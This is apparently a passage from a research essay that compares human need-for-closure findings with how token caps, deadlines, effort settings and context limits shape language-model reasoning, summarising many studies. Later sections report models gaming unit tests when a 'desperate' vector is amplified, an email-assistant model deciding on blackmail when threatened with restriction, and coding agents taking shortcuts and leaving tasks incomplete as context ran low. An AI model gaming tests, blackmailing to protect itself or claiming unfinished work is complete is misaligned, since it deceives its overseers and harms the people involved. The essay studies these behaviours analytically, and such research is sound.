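The researchers then divided 37 students who had worked without pressure into high and low scorers on the improved scale. Low scorers looked an average of 2.4 times at the easiest digits and 4.5 times at the hard ones, while high scorers looked 2.4 times and only 3.3 times. The two groups were about equally accurate. Roets concludes that noise and deadlines reduce both effort and capacity, whereas a high need for closure as a trait reduces only effort. A study of 37 people could easily miss a modest difference in accuracy, but the pattern agrees with the evidence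 from the easiest digits.

An experiment that uses only a deadline or noise therefore cannot show that a motive caused the primacy effect. The motive account depends on studies that increase the desire for an answer in some other way, or that find the same effect in people who score high on trait need for closure. Those studies make it likely that a motive contributes, but they don't show how much of a deadline's effect comes from that motive. The digit task can't show this either, because it has no early and late evidence to compare.

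### Stopping sooner without wanting closure

The motive and capacity accounts both assume that people under pressure treat late evidence badly. Research on fast decisions suggests a third possibility, that people weigh each item they consider correctly but stop sooner. In evidence-accumulation models, such as the diffusion model that the psychologist Roger Ratcliff published in 1978, a person adds up the evidence for and against an option and decides when the total reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes decisions faster but less accurate, which is a reasonable trade when there is a deadline.

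Suppose the manager scores each item in the candidate's file, positive if it favours hiring and negative if it counts against it. If eᵢ is the score of item i, the total after n items is Sₙ = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. The manager stops as soon as Sₙ reaches +θ, which means hire, or −θ, which means reject.

| Item, in file order | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Warm reference | +2 | +2 |
| Strong work history | +1 | +3 |
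| Good interview | +1 | +4 |
| Poor test result | −3 | +1 |
| Complaint from a former employer | −4 | −3 |
| Lukewarm second reference | −2 | −5 |

On a free afternoon, when θ = 5, the manager reads all the items and rejects the candidate, but at 4:40 p.m., when θ = 3, the manager decides to hire after two items.

If the manager reads the file in reverse order, the total goes to −2 and then to −6, so the manager rejects the candidate at either threshold. The order of the pages therefore changes the verdict when θ = 3 but not when θ = 5. This is a primacy effect that appears only under time pressure, even though the manager has judged every item correctly and need not want closure.

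The lower threshold can even be sensible, since a busy manager might reasonably accept the extra risk of error. Suppose each item's points are the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that item is for a good candidate than for a bad one, the items are independent, and good and bad candidates are equally common. A manager who stops at a total of 3 can then be about 95 per cent confident that the candidate is good, compared with about 99 per cent at a total of 5.

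A defender of need-for-closure theory could reply that the urgency tendency is just a lower threshold. That may be true of some people, since the model doesn't explain why the threshold moved. Discomfort with uncertainty could lower it, but so could a calm estimate of the disadvantages of delay, or a line of computer code. Primacy under a deadline is therefore weak evidence of a wish for closure.

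Primacy is harder to explain with this model in experiments where everyone receives all the evidence before giving a verdict. The explanation works there only if people stop counting new evidence once they reach the threshold, even though they go on reading or listening.

It also leaves out resistance after the decision. The basic model ends when the total reaches the threshold, so it makes no prediction about a complaint that turns up later. The simplest extension lets the total keep running. The hurried manager, who decided to hire at +3, then reads the remaining four items. They add −8, which brings the total to −5 and reverses the decision.

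This extension predicts the opposite of freezing. Going from +θ to −θ takes 2θ points of contrary evidence, which is 6 points for the hurried manager and 10 for the unhurried one. People under a deadline should decide sooner and then change their minds more easily, because they based their decision on less evidence. Need-for-closure theory predicts that they will be harder to persuade, as people with a firm opinion were in the noisy condition of the mock-jury experiment.

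The model produces freezing only with an added assumption, such as a rule that evidence counts for less after a decision. If the later items count for only a quarter of their value, the −8 becomes −2, the total is +1, and the manager still hires the candidate. But this discount is itself freezing, and a lower threshold doesn't explain it.

### Limits without motives

Suppose a system has a limited budget but nothing that functions like discomfort at lacking an answer. On the motive account, tightening the budget should not make it seize or freeze, so if it settles early, the cause must be something else. Evidence for a motive would require changing how much the system gains by having an answer while keeping the budget fixed, much as the comedy video did for people.

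The capacity account doesn't require a motive, but its prediction depends on which processing the limit reduces. If a tighter limit leaves less processing for late evidence, early evidence should have more influence on the conclusion. If the person or model still processes all the evidence as thoroughly as before, the account gives no reason to expect this primacy effect.

A threshold is the easiest of these ideas to apply to a machine, because it requires only a running total of evidence and a rule for stopping. If a tight limit lowers the threshold, the system will settle on early evidence much as a hurried person does, but contrary evidence should then dislodge its conclusion more easily. Settling sooner under a tight limit would therefore do little to show which account is right. Greater resistance to the same contrary evidence would be more informative, because a lower threshold can't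 explain it. A loss of capacity still could if the system had failed to take in the contrary evidence, so an experimenter would also have to check that the system had taken it in.

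## What token and time limits do to a model's reasoning

Developers impose many limits that a reasoning model cannot detect until they take effect. These limits differ in this way from the manager's deadline, although Premise 2 treats a tight budget as the model's version of a deadline.

### Which limits a model can register

A token or time limit can change how a model reasons only if it changes the model's input or its trained weights.

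| Limit | How it works | What the model can register beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at a fixed length | Software stops the chain of thought after a set number of tokens | Nothing |
| Budget forcing | Software inserts a marker that ends the reasoning, or the word "Wait" to prolong it | Nothing until the insertion, which then becomes input |
| Shared allowance | One cap covers the reasoning and the answer together | Nothing |
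| Wall-clock deadline | The surrounding system discards a late answer | Nothing |
| Effort setting | Training has linked a value in the prompt to longer or shorter reasoning | The value, from the first token |
| Length penalty | Training rewards correct answers more when they are short | No separate signal, but the weights already reflect the penalty |

The first four rows assume that nobody tells the model about the limit. When a prompt states a limit or asks for haste, the model can respond to the words even if nobody enforces a limit.

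An unannounced cut leaves the tokens before it unchanged, so it can't make the model seize on an early cue. A model may carry some information about how much text it has generated, but it can't use this to prepare for the cut without information about where the cut will fall. If developers repeatedly trained a model under the same cap, it could learn to finish in time, but the cap would then be a learned limit, not an unannounced one.

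Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing in *s1* (2025). To shorten a chain of thought, the software inserts the marker that normally ends it, and the model goes on to its answer. To lengthen one, the software blocks that marker and inserts "Wait". Either insertion can affect only the tokens after it.

### What a cut leaves behind

Accuracy usually rises with the amount of reasoning a model completes before it is cut off. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on 500 multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The model got 50.4 per cent right with no reasoning, 60.0 per cent when cut off at 512 tokens, 70.8 per cent at 2,048 and 76.6 per cent at 8,192. Replacing its reasoning with reasoning of the same length from another question lowered accuracy by about 18 points, so the model was using the content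 of its unfinished reasoning.

A model also tends to be less committed to an answer when its reasoning is cut off early. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that cut chains of thought at successive percentages of their length and measured the probability of each answer option. The probabilities favoured one option more strongly as the model received more of the chain.

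Inserting an end marker doesn't always end the reasoning, either. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) inserted one while several open-weight models were partway through difficult mathematics and programming problems. The models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. When the researchers also opened a code block to make the model start its solution at once, the reasoning often continued in the code's comments. A person with a strong need for closure would presumably take the chance to stop.

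This makes it harder to say how little reasoning a model needs. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) applied budget forcing to a small model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. With 256 tokens of reasoning, it reached at least 95 per cent of the accuracy it had without a cap on two sets of mathematics problems. They suggest that those 256 tokens effectively determine the answer. But the cap applied only to the chain of thought, and the model could write up to 10,000 tokens in total, so it may have finished its working in the answer.

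A model whose chain of thought hits a token cap can even do worse than if it had answered without one. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens four models used when reasoning freely, then capped them at 10, 30, 50 or 70 per cent of that number. The problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. At the 50 per cent cap, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17 per cent of the problems with a chain of thought, but 53 per cent when the prompt told it to give only an answer. Grok 4.1 was much less affected and still solved 83 per cent at the 10 per cent cap.

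Su and colleagues suggest that a broken chain misleads the model because it contains premises without conclusions and variables without values. Even if they are right, this isn't freezing, which requires a conclusion to hold on to. The model may also have run out of tokens before it could answer. They describe no separate token allowance for the answer, and they counted a problem as solved only if the final answer matched exactly, so a chain that used all the tokens would count as a failure whatever the model was about to answer.

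The same difficulty affects any argument that lost accuracy shows premature commitment. Suppose a tighter limit lowers a model's accuracy from 90 to 50 per cent. Some of the new failures may be blank responses, others may be guesses from half-finished calculations, and the rest may be early conclusions that the model would have corrected later. Only this last group resembles freezing, and even there the model had no contrary evidence to resist, because the correction never appeared in the text.

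### When reasoning and answer share an allowance

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning and answer share one token cap. They gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 primary-school word problems, with its reasoning mode on or off. With a 512-token cap, it got 93.1 per cent right without reasoning and 56.9 per cent with it. At 256 tokens, the figures were 87.5 and 18.0 per cent, and 98.6 per cent of the reasoning responses reached the cap.

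They explain these results with a simple formula:

accuracy = F × a₁ + (1 − F) × a₂

Here F is the share of chains that finish within the cap, a₁ is the accuracy of those chains, and a₂ is the accuracy of the ones that don't finish. At 512 tokens, 37.4 per cent finished and were right 99.0 per cent of the time. The other 62.6 per cent were right 31.8 per cent of the time, even though the scoring software searched the unfinished text for a usable number. Overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9 per cent. The formula is true by definition, but it separates failure to finish from bad reasoning. Cutting chains off did not cause the whole gap between 99.0 and 31.8, because easier questions tend to have shorter chains.

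A larger model in the same family, with 27 billion parameters, did much worse at 512 tokens, getting 18.4 per cent right with reasoning and 95.5 per cent without. Only 0.7 per cent of its reasoning chains finished within the limit. Its chains are longer than the smaller model's, so its greater loss of accuracy is not evidence that it seizes more on early conclusions.

Nie and colleagues also passed unfinished chains to a second step with its own token allowance for the answer. On the competition problems that needed reasoning, accuracy was 25.4 points higher than in a similar system where reasoning and answer shared one cap. If the unfinished chains had firmly committed the model to wrong answers, a second step reading the same text should have repeated many of them. The extra tokens let the model complete unfinished work, which may have included finishing some calculations as well as reporting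 results it already had.

### Deadlines in seconds

A deadline for delivering answers can make a system look hasty without changing the model's reasoning. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez had Claude Haiku 5.5 accept or reject simulated laboratory samples based on noisy measurements. If an answer was late, the system automatically rejected the sample. The researchers recorded 1,200 answers with reasoning enabled, using prompts that allowed 60 seconds, and then calculated which answers would have met shorter deadlines. The shorter deadlines could not have influenced the answers, which had already been recorded.

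At a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45 per cent of the answers would have arrived in time. These were worth an average of 0.05 more than rejecting the sample, and the late answers 0.25 more, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1 and accepting a bad one loses 1. About 96 per cent of the on-time answers used no reasoning tokens, while the late ones used a median of 225. The deadline would therefore have removed most of the answers that involved reasoning. Harder decisions may take longer and benefit more from a good answer, so the difference in value doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone.

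In one case from a related experiment, the measurements implied a probability of about 99.98 per cent that a sample was good. The model reasoned and accepted the sample, but its answer missed the 2.1-second deadline, so the system rejected it. Someone who saw only the rejection might call it a snap judgment, although the model had decided to accept.

A fixed deadline can also allow fewer tokens when other people are using the same computer. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Generation slowed, so a 45-second deadline allowed roughly 600 tokens instead of 1,500. The average answer barely changed in length, from 1,359 to 1,430 tokens, so the share of reasoned answers that met the deadline fell from 79.2 to 1.4 per cent.

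### Models that never close their reasoning

Some models have the opposite problem to seizing and keep reasoning without finishing. Oladri and colleagues let their small model generate up to 10,000 tokens on each of 200 AIME problems. Of the chains, 56.5 per cent ended on their own, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5 per cent of those gave the right answer. The other 43.5 per cent reached the limit, and only 11.5 per cent of them gave the right answer. On 30 problems published after the model's training data ended, the 11 chains that finished were all correct and the other 19 were all wrong.

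A problem's position in the exam, a rough guide to its difficulty, explained less than 19 per cent of the variation in whether chains finished. The software always chose the most probable next token, which may have contributed to the endless chains. DeepSeek advises against this method for its R1 models because it can cause repetition, so endless chains may be less common in ordinary use.

An endless chain need not reflect anything like a person's wish to avoid closure. Repeated text may simply make further repetition more probable.

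More reasoning can make a limit harder to meet. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents operate computers, limited ten models to 20 steps per round. Raising the effort setting from low to high improved five of them and left four about the same. The success rate of the tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5 to 3.0 per cent. It used up its steps on repetitive reasoning and reached the limit in 91.9 per cent of its failed rounds.

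### Limits that training builds in

Effort settings and length penalties are better candidates for a model's equivalent of time pressure, because they can affect the reasoning from the start. Carlon and colleagues compared effort settings in gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. At low or medium effort, the models stopped sooner, and their answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers from high-effort chains cut at the same length. High effort could still be more accurate if the model could finish its reasoning.

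Part of this advantage comes from having finished, and part could come from reasoning differently before the end. To separate the two, Carlon and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question at token 512. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished added 3.4 to 15.8 points to its overall lead. Pairs in which neither run had finished changed the lead by between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and none of the accuracy differences in these pairs was statistically clear. Most of the advantage at token 512 therefore came from stopping sooner.

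The lower-effort setting did reduce the number of phrases that introduced an alternative strategy, and a classifier could identify the effort level from the first 64 tokens with an accuracy of 0.70. The model was also more often extremely confident in a wrong answer after a finished lower-effort chain. It gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in 20.9 to 36.0 per cent of these chains, compared with 0.2 to 11.7 per cent of the high-effort chains cut at the same length. This looks more like closure than any effect of an unannounced cut. But a finished chain often states its answer, and a model that has just generated "the answer is C" will give C a very high probability, so the comparison can't separate this effect from a lower tendency to consider alternatives.

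Length penalties work through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts and training makes the ones with higher rewards more probable. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common version, in which the reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 − γL for a correct answer of L tokens. If γ is 0.0001, the reward for a correct answer is 0.90 at 1,000 tokens and 0.85 at 1,500. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of being right after 1,000 tokens and could use another 500 to check its answer. The check lowers the reward by 0.05 whenever the answer was already right, or by 0.045 on average, and raises it by 0.85 whenever it corrects a wrong answer. It therefore increases the expected reward only if it corrects the answer in more than about 5 per cent of all attempts. Training of this kind can lower the model's threshold for stopping, as a deadline does in the evidence-accumulation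 models, without giving it any wish for closure.

A length penalty that is too strong can reward worse answers. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports training a one-billion-parameter model with a penalty of 0.005 per token. Its average response to primary-school problems shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. On those figures, the average reward, which is accuracy minus the penalty, still rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209.

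Better-designed penalties can avoid this loss. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a small model trained by reinforcement learning without a length penalty averaged 45.7 per cent accuracy with 6,613 tokens. An adaptive penalty cut the length to 4,367 tokens, with accuracy at 46.5 per cent. A harsher fixed penalty cut the length to 2,930 tokens, but average accuracy fell to 42.7 per cent, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 32.5 to 25.2 per cent.

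Models can also learn to be brief without a penalty. Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *ConPress* that models reason less about a question when the prompt contains a second one, even just "1+1=?". They collected the short chains of reasoning that led to correct answers and trained the models to imitate them. One model's reasoning on competition problems fell from 6,634 to 2,661 tokens, while its accuracy went from 95.6 to 96.0 per cent. Much of the original reasoning was evidently unnecessary for those problems.

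### Whether length penalties reduce checking

The fairest way to measure how a length penalty affects checking is to compare two reinforcement-learning runs, one with the penalty and one without. Comparing a model before and after penalized training isn't enough, because reinforcement learning can change checking by itself. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that words associated with checking became more common during training without a length penalty, both before and after the correct answer appeared. But in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), reinforcement learning left the overall amount of backtracking almost unchanged, while training the model to imitate worked solutions reduced it.

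*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares responses with and without a penalty on words such as "wait" and "actually", which the developers used in a version of the model meant to answer without extended reasoning. Mathematics responses averaged 7.3 of these words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less steeply, from 0.75 to 0.21, so shorter responses account for part of the drop. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) also reports a large fall in reflection after training that penalized both length and reflection. Because both methods targeted reflective text directly, these results are little evidence of what a penalty on length alone would do.

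*ShorterBetter* (2025) comes closer, since its training rewarded suitable length. After training, productive calculations and steps that led directly to the solution made up a larger share of the text. The other categories, which included verification and self-correction, must therefore have made up a smaller share combined, but this doesn't show how much of the decrease was in checking.

The most direct sign of weaker checking comes from *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which describes training a model to judge computer code by interacting with it. A continuous length penalty first cut the median response from 25,900 to 17,200 tokens, which helped by preventing timeouts. Further training cut it to 12,900, but the average reward fell from 0.777 to 0.755. The median number of interactions fell from 10 to 7 during training, and the paper links the later shortening to weaker verification. In response,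 the developers switched the penalty on and off during training. The drop in reward was small, and it may reflect fewer tests of the code more than reluctance to abandon a first idea.

A model that checks its work less doesn't necessarily correct fewer mistakes. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes rechecking a result from rethinking the approach, and reports that the great majority of rechecks confirm the existing result. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over words such as "wait". Suppressing them only slightly reduces some models' accuracy, yet changes of direction in the text can coincide with changes in a model's internal representation of the answer. A penalty that removed only redundant rechecks would reduce token use without making early conclusions harder to correct, whereas one that removed rethinking would leave more of them uncorrected.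 Counting how often a model writes "wait" is not enough to distinguish these two effects.

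## Limits a model is told about or believes in

A model can give a shorter answer when a user mentions being in a hurry, even if nothing prevents a long one. Unlike an unannounced cutoff, the remark is in the model's input from the start, so it can affect every token of the reasoning. If models have anything like human urgency, it is most likely to appear when they learn of a limit before it takes effect, or act as if one existed.

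### Asking a model to hurry

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, put 2,017 questions to six open-weight models, with both a normal prompt and an urgent one. The urgent prompt was the same except for an added sentence or two at the end, which the researchers drew at random from a list of ten. One example is "I'm in a big hurry right now. Please give me the answer quickly!!!" Nobody enforced a limit. The averages for the six models were:

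| Question set | Change in tokens | Accuracy, normal prompt | Accuracy, urgent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (commonsense science) | −10.6% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K (primary-school word problems) | −8.4% | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | −5.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% |

With the urgent prompt, the models wrote slightly less and were no less accurate. On the hard set, GPQA Diamond, all six models scored higher with it, three by less than half a point and three by 3 to 4 points. The set has only 198 questions, so 4 points is about eight questions, and the gain may not be reliable. Wang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to hurry may steer it away from needless exploration.

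They also see the smaller percentage cut on hard questions as a sign that models balance brevity against difficulty. But the percentage is smaller on GPQA because those responses were much longer to begin with. Five of the six models cut more tokens from their GPQA responses than from their OpenbookQA ones. QwQ-32B cut 515 tokens per response on GPQA and 98 on OpenbookQA.

People who rush usually make more mistakes, as students did on the easiest digits in Roets's experiment. The models' accuracy held steady, but they may still have settled on their answers sooner, because an early answer to an easy question is usually right. The drop in tokens doesn't show that they did, since a model that normally settles halfway through a 300-token response could leave out 30 tokens of later explanation and still settle at the same point. To find out whether the models settled sooner, the researchers would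 have needed to force them to answer partway through their responses.

It is also unclear whether the models were responding to time. Wang and colleagues point out that "quick" and "brief" have similar meanings, so a request for a quick answer may make short text more probable. An experimenter could test this by adding to the prompt that long answers will arrive as fast as short ones. If the model had been shortening its answers to save the user's time, they should return to their normal length.

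Models can at least connect length with time when asked. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues showed the same six models pairs of responses and asked which had taken longer to generate, assuming a constant speed. Without further hints, the models were right 67 to 92 per cent of the time.

### A countdown that reasoning uses up

Wang and colleagues also built a game in which reasoning uses up time. A model moves through an eight-by-eight grid to find a bomb before it explodes, and every token the model generates takes a fixed amount off a 300-second clock. At each step, the model is told how many seconds are left. In a control version, it looks for treasure with no clock.

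Two of the four models in this experiment, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, generated fewer tokens per step as the clock ran down in the bomb game. Token use stayed about level in the treasure hunt, which had no clock, so the drop probably wasn't just a result of later steps being easier. This is some of the better evidence that a model can respond to growing time pressure. Yet all four models used more tokens per step on average with the clock than without it. QwQ-32B averaged 2,624 tokens in the bomb game and 2,472 in the treasure hunt. With the clock, success rates rose for some models and fell for others.

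A harder version of the task comes closer to seizing and freezing. The bomb moves, and the model must choose between spending time to detect its new position and heading for the old one. The manager has a similar choice between rereading the candidate's file and acting on a first impression. If time pressure caused freezing, the model should check the bomb's position less often as time ran out, even when a check was worth the time. Wang and colleagues report success rates, steps and token use for this version, which can't show whether that happened.

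### Context anxiety

A context window is the largest amount of text, input and output together, that a model can work with at once. Coding agents, which read files and run commands for hours, often nearly fill it.

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the model behaved in the company's coding agent, Devin. As the model neared the end of its context window, it summarized its progress and became more decisive about finishing. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed it was near the end, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the tokens it had left were precise but consistently too low. "Believed" need only mean that the model's text and actions treated the limit as close. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety".

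Telling the model at the start of a conversation not to wrap up early wasn't enough, so Cognition repeated the reminder at the end of the prompt. Its engineers then found a simpler remedy, which was to switch on a million-token context window but cap the agent's use at 200,000 tokens. With that setup, the model behaved normally and stopped taking the shortcuts.

This is close to the right experiment for testing urgency, because it changes the limit a model believes in without giving it more room to use. If the model had taken shortcuts because it had trouble handling long conversations, it should have kept taking them in conversations of the same length. It seems instead to have rushed because it believed it had less room left than it did. But Cognition published no counts of shortcuts before and after the change, and the larger window may have altered other things about how the model ran.

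### Models that give up on long answers

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied context anxiety more systematically with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 2 disks need 3 moves and 12 disks need 4,095. Six models had to list every move. The researchers did not mention any limit in the prompt.

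A separate language model searched each chain of thought for any suggestion that the answer would be too long to write out. The researchers classed a failure as anxiety-driven when the model gave up for this reason. Such failures made up 73 per cent of all failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, but only 5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had trouble with.

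The researchers also asked each model how many tokens its solution had taken. Models overestimated by about 24 per cent when they had shown context anxiety and underestimated by 19 per cent when they hadn't. Igbinedion and colleagues propose that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens the solution will need.

It is hard to establish that overestimation causes giving up, because the models gave their estimates after they had finished, when they could see the solution, and the estimates covered only the final answer. Giving up could also cause the overestimate, since a model that gives up tends to leave a short answer, and models may overestimate the length of short texts. To show that overestimation is the cause, researchers would need to ask for an estimate before the model starts, or change the estimate and see whether the model still gives up.

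Sometimes the models were right that the answer wouldn't fit. Igbinedion and colleagues put one move at about 25 tokens for Claude models, so the 12-disk solution needs roughly 102,000 tokens, well over their output limit of 64,000. By the study's own accuracy figures, 12-disk puzzles account for more than a third of each Claude model's failures. DeepSeek-R1 needed about 53,000 of its 60,000 tokens for the moves alone, which left little room for reasoning if that counted toward the same limit.

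Even with the same model and number of disks, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the detector found context anxiety. But on 50 chains of thought that three people labelled, the detector flagged 21 per cent of those they judged free of context anxiety and missed 20 per cent of those they judged to show it.

Training can reduce this behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on correct solutions whose reasoning showed no context anxiety, using only puzzles with an even number of disks, then tested it on odd numbers. With seven disks, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 63 to 34 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent, or one more puzzle out of 30. The model evidently failed at that difficulty mostly because the puzzle was too hard for it. With five disks, accuracy rose from 76.7 to 83.3 per cent.

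### Is giving up a form of closure?

Need-for-closure theory predicts that a deadline makes people more likely to settle on an answer. A model that abandons the puzzle does not settle on one. The manager would likewise avoid closure by returning the candidate's file with a note saying there wasn't time to decide.

The model may instead have reached closure on a different question, whether the solution will fit. It may seize on an early impression that the solution won't fit and never attempt it. This would count as freezing only if the model kept to that conclusion despite good evidence that it had enough room. Cognition had to repeat its reminders, which could be a sign of such resistance, but an instruction at the start of a long conversation may also lose influence whatever it is about.

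The lengths of the answers are also inconclusive. Urgency should shorten the work, but correct Tower of Hanoi answers were 54 per cent longer when the chain of thought showed context anxiety. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, answers with context anxiety were shorter.

The shortcuts Cognition reported fit the theory better than the abandoned puzzles do, because an agent that chooses a doubtful fix and declares the job done has given an answer sooner than it needed to.

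### What later models do

Anthropic's engineers had the same problem with Sonnet 4.5. Compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary, didn't stop the model from wrapping up early, so they had to clear the conversation and hand the work to a fresh agent. They could later drop these resets with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic reports "largely removed that behavior on its own". This is an engineer's observation, without measurements of how often either model stopped early.

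The behaviour may depend on the task and the warning as much as on the model. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, tested four newer models at NVIDIA. They gave each model a tool for compacting its own history, a live display of how full its context was, and a warning when the context was nearly full. In one set of tasks, the models answered 90 questions about US federal receipts and spending by searching a large collection of documents.

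With a 64,000-token budget, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to its first warning by giving an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their history, which let them continue the search. Opus's response looks much more like closure than abandoning a puzzle does, because it gave a definite answer when it could have made room to look for more evidence.

Choosing to answer rather than compact its context may also have lowered Opus's score. At small budgets, Opus scored lower when it managed its own context than when the software compacted it automatically. But Opus used the compaction tool in only 4 per cent of tasks, so it may have answered because it was unfamiliar with the tool. Devoto and colleagues did not examine whether its answers relied too heavily on the documents it had read first.

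They use "context anxiety" differently, to mean compacting too early. Their standard instructions told the models to consider compacting only when the context was 85 per cent full. Without that instruction, and with a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first compacted when the context was 29 per cent full and Opus 5.5 when it was 16 per cent full. At budgets of this size or larger, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points below the automatic system without the instruction. Kimi's developers had penalized overly long attempts during training, which may have taught it to save tokens it could have used. A model that compacts early is still working on the question, so this behaviour is not evidence of urgency.

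### Desperation and the token budget

In people, urgency is thought to come from the discomfort of lacking an answer. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looked for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, including some that might play a similar role.

The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who feels that emotion. The model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is a vector, a pattern of internal activity associated with the concept of that emotion. They could then measure how active the vector was in other text, or add it to the model's activity while it worked, which is called steering.

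The "desperate" vector became active in a long coding session where the model's chain of thought read, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient." The "happy" vector became less active at about the same point. The researchers present this as one of several short illustrations. They don't report how often running low on tokens has this effect, or compare the session with one where the model had plenty left.

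The researchers' evidence that the "desperate" vector affects behaviour comes from other tasks. In seven programming problems, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. It could admit this or game the tests. The model gamed the tests about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers suppressed the vector, and about 70 per cent of the time when they strengthened it by the same amount. Steering with the "calm" vector had the reverse effect.

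In one of these problems, the model had to add up a list of 100,000 numbers faster than Python's standard function can. The numbers in the tests happened to be evenly spaced, so a formula could give the total at once. With the desperate vector strengthened, the model wrote code that checked ten numbers and, if they were evenly spaced, applied the formula to the whole list. The code passed the tests but would give wrong totals for many other lists. The model's text showed no sign of desperation.

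Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how the vector changed during a similar attempt without steering. It started low, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. People with a strong need for closure might feel similar relief when they reach an answer.

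But the steered model did not freeze on its first idea, the standard function. It gave up this correct general solution when a test failed. In an unsteered run that ended honestly, the model also tried alternatives but returned to the standard function and concluded that the test was too strict. Here the desperate vector seems to have made the model less attached to its early conclusion. Passing the tests is also a particular outcome, so the behaviour is closer to a need for specific closure than to a wish for any firm answer.

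One test scenario in the study had a deadline. An earlier version of the model played an email assistant that learned of a plan to restrict it and found out that the executive responsible was having an affair. The "desperate" vector was highly active as the model noted that seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. In a related scenario, strengthening the vector raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent. The researchers didn't vary the time remaining, and the threat to the assistant may have mattered more than the deadline.

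Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether desperation makes a model settle earlier or hold on longer. Researchers could test the first by steering the model while it works on questions with known answers and making it answer at several points along the way. They could test the second by waiting until the model has settled, inserting the same contrary evidence with and without steering, and comparing how often it changes its answer.

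Other observations suggest that distress-like representations don't always accompany quick decisions. In training transcripts, the "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" vectors were active while the model repeatedly checked its answer. In one case it announced its "FINAL FINAL answer" and then checked again.

### Urgency or text about urgency

These results could mean that Sonnet 4.5 has a functional counterpart of urgency, a state that affects behavior in some of the same ways without necessarily involving any feeling. A shortage of tokens seems to activate the desperate vector, and strengthening the vector makes the model more likely to cut corners. The vector also responds to failed tests and to a user facing eviction, so it is not specific to deadlines. Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply subjective experience. The Luo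 Lab at Stanford considers it debatable whether we can learn about emotional computations in biological brains by studying those in a language model.

Or the model may simply have learned how people write about deadlines. Characters who are short of time hurry, skip steps and wrap things up. A model trained to continue such text may do the same when its input mentions a shrinking budget. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors probably come largely from this early training on human writing, and that the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. The vectors also mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few tokens, whereas a hurried person usually stays hurried until the work is done. But a model can attend to earlier tokens, so it could reproduce the same state at each step without storing it.

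The two accounts overlap, because a pattern the model learned from human writing could function as urgency. They still lead to different predictions. Need for closure should have the same effects whatever raises it. If the desperate vector is the model's general counterpart to need for closure, a series of failed tests that activates the vector should make the model settle early on its next question, just as a token warning would. Suppressing the vector should weaken the effect of the warning.

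If the model has only learned how text about deadlines usually continues, failed tests need not affect the next question. The wording of a warning should also matter a great deal, with "Hurry, we're almost out of tokens!" making the model settle sooner than a plain "95% used".

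## How early a model settles on its answer

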